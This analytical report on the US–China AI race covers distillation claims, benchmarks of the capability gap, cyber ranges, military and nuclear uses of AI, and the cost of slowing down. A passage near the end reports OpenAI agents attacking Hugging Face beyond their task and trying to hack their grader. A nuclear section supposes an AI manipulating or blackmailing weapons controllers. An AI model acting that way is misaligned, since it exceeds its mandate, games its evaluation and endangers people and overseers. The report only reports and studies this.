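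The six companies allegedly used resellers called "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them. The agencies advised American companies to look for unusual accounts and share what they found. They also suggested subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers so the answers would be less useful for training.

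China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as groundless the next day, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The US agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object that the Chinese companies evaded blocks and broke the terms of use to do it.

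It is harder to settle how much distillation explains. The US agencies call it the "critical core" of the six companies' work. In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees similarly attributed much of China's "apparent progress" to capabilities extracted from American models, in a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). They also blamed American firms for helping to supply training data.

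A US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). The Reuters investigation drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. None of the published accusations measures distillation's effect across China's AI industry (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026).

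Release dates limit how much distillation can explain. The US agencies list Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by Epoch AI's dates, those models came out in February, August and September of that year. DeepSeek could have used them only for later updates to R1 and V3.

The agencies also accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, which is very little time for a model of that size, so the data probably shaped only the last stages of training. Those stages matter a great deal for skills such as programming, and Moonshot could have used older American models earlier, but it still had to build the underlying model itself. The public evidence therefore better supports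 the view that data from American models was one of several reasons for K3's abilities than that it was the main one.

### Invention under scarcity

Chinese developers have also found their own ways to do more with fewer chips. DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs about $0.04 per task to run on the tests used by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, while OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol costs $1.04. On the same company's index in August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored within a point of Chinese models with 28 to 63 times as many parameters (Willison, 2026).

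Some claims about cheap Chinese AI are exaggerated. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 omits the cost of earlier experiments and, as the US agencies complain, of any distilled data. But the running costs really are low, and the United States cannot block ideas that researchers have in China. Export controls can only reduce the number of chips available to test them.

### How researchers measure the gap

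Most estimates of lead time are backward-looking and measure how long ago the best American model reached the score that the best Chinese model has today. A forward-looking estimate predicts how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a detailed analysis by an independent commentator, gives both estimates, calculated after K3 came out. On the trend at that time, Chinese models were about six months behind on the backward-looking estimate, and would need about 11 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners in April. The forward-looking estimate is more useful to a government considering a pause, but it is less certain because it is a forecast.

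Epoch AI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing office, both combine many benchmarks with a method from school examinations called item response theory. In CAISI's version, each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model solves half of the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. Unlike a simple average of scores, this method accounts for how hard each task is.

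In April 2026 CAISI (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. Each 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times higher. It would solve about 93 per cent of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind, close to the level of GPT-5 in August 2025.

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI's results differed because of the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent on public mathematics contests, so no model could do much better. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, it scored 44 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.5. Developers can train a model for well-known tests, so an unpublished test is usually better evidence of general ability. CAISI had also chosen its benchmarks in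 advance, so it could not pick ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

Private tests don't always favour American models, however. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on a fully private test of office work, with 1,543 points to Fable's 1,574. K3 took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

K3's price shows why lead time alone can be misleading. Moonshot made K3 almost three times the size of its previous model and raised the price of its output from $4 to $15 per million tokens. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 cost $0.94 per task, almost as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot narrowed the gap in quality but gave up most of its price advantage. An expensive model is also harder for a country with few chips to run for many users.

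Unreleased models are the largest unknown. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public could not buy a model of similar ability until Fable 5 came out in June. A comparison based on public releases would therefore miss about three and a half months of Anthropic's lead. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend perhaps a month longer on safety testing before release.

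### The latest estimates

The best American model is only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's report on Stanford's AI Index. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with closed ones on 70 tests of hacking skills. Artificial Analysis's most recent score for a leading Chinese model is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an update of K3, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), a South Korean newspaper article.

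| Source | Date of latest data | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | December 2025 | Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | Best American and Chinese models | 2.7 per cent |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
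| UK AISI | Mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models at hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis | October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and best American model | 3 points |

The average gap between open and closed models on Epoch AI's index in early 2026 was 8 points. That is only about 5 per cent of the leading model's score, but it is a large difference, equal to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

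Artificial Analysis's scores are hard to compare over time. Moonshot's K3 scored 57 at launch, but Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3 (Max)* later listed it at 44, probably because Artificial Analysis had changed its index. K3.1 Pro's lower score of 55 in October therefore doesn't mean that Moonshot's models got worse.

### From DeepSeek R1 to December 2026

*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. DeepSeek's R1 changed that view in January 2025. According to the Stanford report, quoted by Business Today (2026), the gap is "effectively closed", and R1 briefly matched the best American model that February. American models soon pulled ahead again, and by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 was about seven points above R1 on Epoch AI's index. In November,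 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model so far but was still behind the leading American ones.

The gap appeared to shrink quickly in 2026. The UK's AISI found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind at hacking through most of 2025, but the gap then fell to 4 to 7 months. Bloomberg Intelligence had put Chinese models 10 to 15 per cent behind US models over the previous year, but measured a gap of 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had just reached the top of a global ranking for programming by AI agents.

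Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a web page design test, a result that Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated as a turning point. It also came third on Artificial Analysis's index, and Chow wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks.

K3 did much worse at hacking and advanced mathematics. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, made up of 41 tasks, the best American models used a flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser to gain the ability to run any code on 20 tasks on average, while K3 never did. K3 also scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, on a benchmark of very hard mathematics.

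By October the gap on general indexes was small again. K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the overall gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Both figures predate the American models released in November.

That month the flow of American chips and model outputs to China began to slow. Washington restricted chip supplies to data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation. The two measures delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

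Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible gap of up to nine months. These are forecasts, and nobody can measure the effect until the next Chinese models come out. Even then, it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown came from losing chips rather than distillation, because both losses began in the same month.

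### Is the gap narrowing?

The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed between early 2025 and October 2026 on indexes that emphasise everyday programming and office tasks. The evidence from broader measures is mixed. CAISI's trend lines show an American lead of roughly eight months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models grew slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. That comparison is not exactly between the two countries, but the best open-weight models were mostly Chinese.

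The choice of index can reverse a forecast. When scaling01 extended the trends as of July 2026, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but would never catch up on Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's index is better for judging general ability, because it adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark and doesn't rely on hand-picked weights. Artificial Analysis's index is better for predicting which model a business would want to buy.

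On balance, Chinese developers have nearly caught up at common commercial tasks but are still several months behind at the hardest ones. The premise that the American lead is small enough to lose is well supported. The United States would probably lose its lead if it paused for a year and China kept going at the same speed, but probably not if it paused for only a month or two.

### When the strongest models stay private

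China's record of catching up may be a poor guide to the future if American companies keep their strongest models for themselves, because nobody can distil a model without access to it. K3's weak results at hacking may be an early example. Public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against hacking, so Moonshot would have found few good answers to copy. The Decoder also links K3's weak results to distillation. But other Chinese developers may be finding another way to improve at hacking, since DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came second on Artificial Analysis's hacking index in October.

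Companies also have to earn money from their models. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview for selected partners but soon sold the public Fable 5, which scores almost as high. Competition among American companies makes it hard for any one to hold back a profitable model for long, unless a government requires all of them to do so. If they kept their models private, rivals would have a stronger reason to steal weights and hire away staff.

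By the rough calculation above, China's chip shortage alone would put it about ten months behind if all the leaks stopped, and rediscovering American methods would add to that. Anthropic's forecast of a lead of 12 to 24 months is plausible under those conditions, but much less plausible if China can keep hiring researchers, renting chips or buying access to American models under false names.

The same channels would help the United States if it fell behind. American developers could read Chinese papers, download Chinese open-weight models and distil any that were on sale, and they would have far more chips to apply what they learned. The lead would be much harder to regain if Chinese companies had stopped publishing their best models and were already using them to speed up their research.

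## Whether better AI turns into power over a rival

A lead of several months matters to a government only if the government can use it. The first premise of the no-slowdown argument, that leading in AI brings great power, depends on four steps. A country must build a better model, and the model must give it a capability it lacked, such as finding software flaws that everyone else has missed. The country must then use that capability widely enough to matter, and its rival must fail to counter the effect.

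Better AI often doesn't give a country power over a rival. A model that does well on tests may fail at a job that takes weeks. An army can buy a good system and then need years to train people to use it. A rival that sees a threat coming can copy the system or move its missiles out of reach. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from RAND, the political scientist Karl Mueller assumes that armed forces and major economies would need more than a few years to use AGI widely. He adds that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to make better use of it.

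### Hacking

Better AI turns into power over a rival most directly in hacking, because an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out without building anything. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into and move through without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network, and another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described Anthropic's model as a step up from earlier ones. A month later, a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

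By December two models had solved AISI's hardest range, which contained no deliberately planted flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

AISI acknowledges that its ranges have had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Solving one shows that a model can carry out a long attack by itself, but not that it could do so on a military network with people watching. But real networks can also be easier targets. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests, mostly through basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

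It is less clear whether attackers or defenders gain more. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared a few large American technology firms, which Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access. The American firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, but the number they exploited didn't change, so finding more flaws didn't reduce the attacks that Mosk could count.

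Mosk also concludes that restricted access left software security uneven between countries. This finding is some of the best evidence that a lead in AI can become a national advantage. Chinese software probably still contains flaws that a model like Mythos Preview would find, and an American intelligence agency with access to such a model could look for them.

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers will gain more from AI because defenders can't yet use it as freely. An attacker can let a program try thousands of break-ins and ignore the failures, while a hospital that lets a program change its systems risks switching off something vital. When Chismon wrote in September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

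Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers used hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and they exploited only known weaknesses. These attackers therefore depend less on having the best models than on victims failing to fix known problems. A frontier lead helps a large software company that can repair its products quickly, but does little for an organisation that is slow to install the repairs.

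Damage from hacking is also usually temporary, because engineers can restore a power grid or communications system. A government gains most from the damage if it can act before the repairs are finished, for example in the first days of a war.

### Drones, planning and factories

Turning better AI into military power takes more steps for conventional forces. In the RAND collection, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon points out that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances. A better model could improve such drones by recognising targets or steering when the enemy jams the radio link. But a country still has to make the drones. Ukraine built about two million in 2024, many with Chinese motors, batteries and cameras. China could supply its own army with these parts on a scale the United States would struggle to match.

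AI can also speed up planning. Emelia Probasco of CSET reported in 2024 that a US Army corps using Maven, a system that combines sensor data and helps select targets, could do with about 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. But the Pentagon had started Maven in 2017, and the corps needed several years of exercises to learn to use it well. The supply of munitions also limits what a military can do. In CSIS war games over Taiwan, American forces typically fired all their long-range anti-ship missiles within a week, and choosing targets faster would have used them up sooner.

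Fearon expects engineering, production and training to delay almost every military use of AI. He suggests that the greatest advantage may go to the country that uses AI to make its arms industry much more productive, and that doing so depends on politics and organisation as well as good models. He also guesses that better targeting would favour defenders, because attackers must cross open ground to take territory.

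One exception is that if China got much better targeting first, it could disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and the United States would need time to disperse and protect them. Fearon also thinks a country that could remove every intruder from its own networks while shutting down its rival's military communications would have a great advantage in the short run, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides could hack each other, neither could be sure its own weapons would work, which might make both more cautious.

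Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects armies to adopt AI faster than one would predict from their habits. In his chapter of the RAND collection, he accepts that slow purchasing and a preference for human control may delay adoption, but argues that armies will find the delays intolerable because they fear falling behind. That fear can lead them to order new software sooner, but factories still take years to build.

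### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

China and the United States each hide some of their nuclear weapons, on submarines or mobile launchers, so that they could retaliate after a surprise attack. This second-strike ability makes it extremely dangerous to invade a nuclear power. To gain lasting control over a nuclear-armed rival by force, a country would need to destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons first or shoot down whatever survived. AI might help it find submarines and launchers in huge amounts of sensor data, or guide a much better missile defence.

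Fearon's chapter, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, argues that neither is likely to work. An attacker would have to hit submarines, launchers, bombers and buried warheads at almost the same time, with thousands of pieces of equipment working as planned, and could never rehearse the whole operation. Even one surviving launcher could destroy a city. If the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.95 per cent chance against each launcher.

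The rival would also respond. Fearon lists many possible countermeasures, most of which do not require advanced AI:

- It could add decoys and choose the movements of its launchers by the equivalent of a coin toss, which no AI could predict without seeing the coin.
- If AI made the oceans transparent, it could keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Qinghai in China, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces.
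- It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes.
- It could overwhelm a missile defence with decoys and manoeuvring missiles, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country in advance. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields there.

Fearon argues that the stronger side usually won wars between great powers in the past, but that crises between nuclear powers are like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 per cent the size of America's, but the United States has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let the United States conquer China, or China the United States.

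Fearon concedes he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He also accepts that AI might make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, which would push rivals to build more weapons and perhaps take more risks with them.

Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, since by hypothesis people can't yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

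The gorilla comparison is a good reason for uncertainty, but it doesn't show that a way past the countermeasures exists. A superintelligence would still need sensors in the sea and interceptors in the air, and a rival would probably notice a country building them. Attacks that need little new equipment, such as breaking into command systems or manipulating officials, are a more serious danger. The countermeasures against those attacks work only if the rival adopts them in time. Fearon's case is therefore strong for AI at roughly human level, but much less certain for a superintelligence that arrives before the rival has prepared.

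### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States has already had a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb. It lasted about four years, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, helped speed up the Soviet program, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design.

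The atomic bomb contributed to Japan's surrender, though historians disagree about how much. The United States won few concessions from the Soviet Union with it. While only the United States had the bomb, Stalin tightened his control of eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin. The United States then sent bombers to Britain, but an airlift kept the city supplied until Stalin lifted the blockade. The American monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on western Europe, but it is hard to know whether Stalin would otherwise have launched one.

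The gains were small partly because the United States had few bombs, about 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. It had invented the weapon but could not deploy it widely enough to dictate terms. A nuclear war would also have left a large Soviet army within reach of western Europe, exposing US allies to retaliation.

The US nuclear monopoly differs from an AI lead in several ways, some of which favour the no-slowdown argument. Early bombs needed scarce plutonium, while a country with enough chips can copy a new AI model across its data centres in hours. AI can also help to build its successor, which a bomb could not do. Other differences make an AI lead less useful. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons until 1949, but China already has hundreds. A country that is behind in AI also still has last year's model to work with. Dan Wang, in a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute, calls himself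 "a skeptic only of the decisive strategic advantage", not of AI itself, and the years of the US nuclear monopoly give that position some support.

### Ding on diffusion and Kahl on separate races

Over decades, a country can also gain power by growing richer than its rivals. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied how this happened in past industrial revolutions in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He found that the countries that rose were those that spread general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools, electricity and computers, through the most industries. This mattered more than inventing new products and dominating the industries that make them, which is a common explanation for a country's rise.

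In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, and many of the best scientists were European. But the United States became the leading economy, which Ding attributes to its wide use of machine tools and interchangeable parts. A century later, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, because American businesses made wider use of computers. In Ding's account, the advantage came from training large numbers of ordinary engineers and connecting them with inventors.

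Ding's finding suggests that an American lead in frontier models could matter less than how well each country uses AI, which is also the assumption behind China's AI+ policy. That doesn't mean China will win, because Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them. His evidence also comes from only three industrial revolutions. It concerns long-run economic growth, and a war could end long before wider adoption made either country richer.

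In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article for Foreign Affairs, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl argues that there is no single lead to win. The US and China compete over frontier models, computing power, global adoption of their technology, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. An advantage in one area doesn't automatically bring an advantage in the others. The result could be what Kahl calls "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies keep the best models while Chinese companies sell cheaper AI around the world and put more of it into machines.

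In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre had already identified at least five races, including separate ones to bring AI into national security organisations and into the economy. A country can win the race to innovate but lose both of these.

The evidence on chips, models and robots supports Kahl's account of the present. His argument is weaker as a prediction because the races may not stay separate. An AI that could design robots, run factories and write military software as well as the best engineers would let its owner turn a lead in models into leads elsewhere. The speed would depend on how easily the AI could take over work that people do now.

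### AI that replaces workers may spread faster

The technologies Ding studied needed people to learn how to use them. Factory owners took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because the largest improvements came only after they had redesigned their factories. An AI that could replace an office worker might need much less preparation. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicted "drop-in remote workers", which a company could take on much like a new employee. These systems could also do some of the redesigning and make up for a shortage of trained engineers, the main thing that slowed adoption in Ding's cases.

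Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He added that businesses won't necessarily hand over every task AI can do. Laws, liability and customers' preferences would slow some businesses down, and AI that only does computer tasks can't lay bricks or repair a ship.

Fast diffusion would favour the country with more computing power, because every AI worker needs chips to run on. The United States has about 12 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million. If each H100-equivalent ran one AI worker, a figure chosen only for illustration, the United States would add about 7 per cent to its labour force and China less than 1 per cent. China's better factories and faster adoption might not make up for this gap.

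The best reply to Ding is therefore that AI could replace workers. This makes the premise that AI brings great power more plausible, and it would shorten the wait for that power from decades to years. But a follower's slightly older models could replace workers too.

### What a six-month lead could achieve

A six-month lead is worth having in hacking. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, a model six months newer could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long, and the strongest models released since have exceeded it. The leader could use the time to repair its own software, and the repairs would remain in place after the rival caught up. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the time before strong hacking tools become widely available a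 "defender's window".

The leader could also break into its rival's networks and stay there. In 2024, American agencies said a Chinese hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some American infrastructure for at least five years. Access gained during a short lead could far outlast the lead, although the rival might find the intruders once it had better models of its own.

Six months would be enough to update the software in existing drones and command systems, which might decide a close battle if a conventional war took place during those months. Six months would be too short to build new arms factories, retrain an army or construct a national missile defence. A country also could not spread AI through most of its economy in that time, even if the systems worked as well as skilled employees.

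Recursive self-improvement could make a six-month lead worth much more, because the leader might gain the equivalent of several years of research. But it would still have only six months to build and deploy what the AI had invented. To gain lasting power over China in that time, the United States would have to disable or bypass China's nuclear forces before China could respond, using mainly software, persuasion and equipment it already had.

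## What slowing down would cost the leader

The fifth premise of the no-slowdown argument is that the leader would fall behind its rival if it slowed down. This is clearly false for a few weeks of safety testing and probably true for a halt of several years. For delays between those lengths, the answer depends on how much the rival would slow down too, which it might do unintentionally because it learns so much from the leader.

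### Four ways to slow down

People use the word "slowdown" for at least four policies. Under safety testing, a company checks a model for dangerous abilities before selling it, while its researchers carry on with the next one. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the example of capping the computing power that laboratories use for research while letting them keep selling their existing models. A short pause stops the training of new models for a fixed time, and an indefinite halt stops it until someone decides it is safe to continue.

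The table shows how each policy would change an eight-month lead. In the last column, half of the follower's progress depends on the leader's.

| Policy | Delay to the leader | Lead left if the follower keeps its speed | Lead left if the follower half depends on the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | A few days to a month | 7 to 8 months | 7.5 to 8 months |
| Pacing: half speed for a year | 6 months | 2 months | 5 months |
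| Short pause of three months | 3 months | 5 months | 6.5 months |
| Indefinite halt | One month for every month | None after 8 months | None after 16 months |

The one-month estimate for safety testing is roughly the extra time that American companies may spend on tests before release. Even a month is probably too high, because testing delays sales more than research.

### How much of the lead a slowdown uses up

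In the second row of the table, the leader runs at half speed for a year. It makes six months of normal progress while the follower makes twelve, so its lead shrinks from eight months to two.

But Chinese developers read American papers, hire people from American companies and train on the outputs of American models. If American progress slowed, they would have less to learn. If half of the follower's progress depends on the leader's, halving the leader's speed cuts the follower's speed by a quarter. The follower then makes nine months of progress in the year, so the leader loses three months and keeps five. For any slowdown, the sum is

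lead lost = length of slowdown × (1 − leader's speed) × (1 − dependence)

where speed is a fraction of normal speed and dependence is the share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader's. If dependence were 1, the follower would stop whenever the leader stopped and could never overtake. If it were 0, the leader would lose a month of its lead for every month of progress it gave up.

Nobody has measured this dependence. *America First*, a newsletter essay, proposes measuring it as the share of any release by a non-American laboratory that is "downstream of the public capabilities of US models". If that share were high, a slowdown by American companies alone might hold back the whole frontier and still preserve their lead. The essay describes this as speculation.

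A rough estimate from Parrack's figures is that Chinese laboratories plausibly owe about half their progress to American work, though that may be too high. He calculates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of AI. On its own, the Chinese laboratory would therefore move at about 53 per cent of the American speed. In practice the gap has stayed fairly steady for years, so Chinese laboratories have been improving about as fast as American ones. Much of the other 47 per cent probably comes from American work, although Chinese laboratories also learn from each other and may be more efficient.

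A developer could get better evidence by training two copies of the same model, one with data from American models and one without, and comparing them. Chinese companies could do this but have no reason to publish the result. Outsiders can watch how long Chinese developers take to match skills that American companies keep off the market, such as advanced hacking. The American restrictions of November 2026 are another, messier test.

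The effect might also be delayed. A follower eight months behind still has eight months of American work to learn from, so it could keep catching up for some time after the leader slowed down. A year at half speed would therefore probably shorten the lead by three to six months.

The size of the US lead before any slowdown is also uncertain. On Epoch AI's index, it has ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023. If the United States had a four-month lead and lost six months, it would end up two months behind. That would matter more if AI were already speeding up its own development.

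### The price of safety rules

Most of the safety laws American legislators have passed or debated would not slow research in this way. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated their cost in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), looking mainly at California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test for catastrophic abilities, report dangerous results and protect whistleblowers.

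Alexander started with the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, which he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed a company such as OpenAI would spend $25 million to do the same work. He thought training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the real cost about ten times higher, or 1 per cent. He allowed another 1 per cent for likely future demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

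He also assumed that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China. A 2 per cent rise in training costs would then reduce the largest model an American company could train from 10 times the size of China's best to 9.8 times. World computing power has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, and at that rate a 2 per cent loss equals about six days of growth.

The estimate depends on the price of a training run. For a company that spent $1 billion on one, the same $25 million would be 2.5 per cent, before counting any delays. Alexander also considers what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and ten such rules eventually passed. Training would then cost twice as much, a setback equal to about seven months of growth in computing power, which could decide a close race. No legislature has come near that, but the figure of 1 or 2 per cent applies only to rules about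 testing and disclosure, and a legal limit on the speed of research would set the leader back far more.

Alexander doubts that safety rules would help China even slightly. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect their model weights, and the same protection keeps out Chinese spies. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. He argues that anyone mainly worried about the lead should care much more about chip exports than about safety rules. He cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimates that unrestricted sales of advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage in computing power added during 2026 from at least 10 times to about 2 times.

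He is more concerned about laws that discourage people from using AI. He writes that Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would require schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it for discrimination every year. Large AI companies can absorb a fixed cost, but a small clinic might decide not to use AI at all. This matters for the race because China is strongest in putting AI to use.

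### Amodei's proposal and its limit

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development, which goes considerably further than testing. According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), he had still thought in January that a slowdown was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on without the democracies. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

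Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack the company, which had nothing to do with their task. They sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

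His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

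Only the second and third steps would slow anyone down directly. Puel calls Anthropic's commitment the first unilateral one by a laboratory, but a modest one. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had not promised to slow down alone, so the speedup breaks no commitment, but it shows how little the first step changes the pace.

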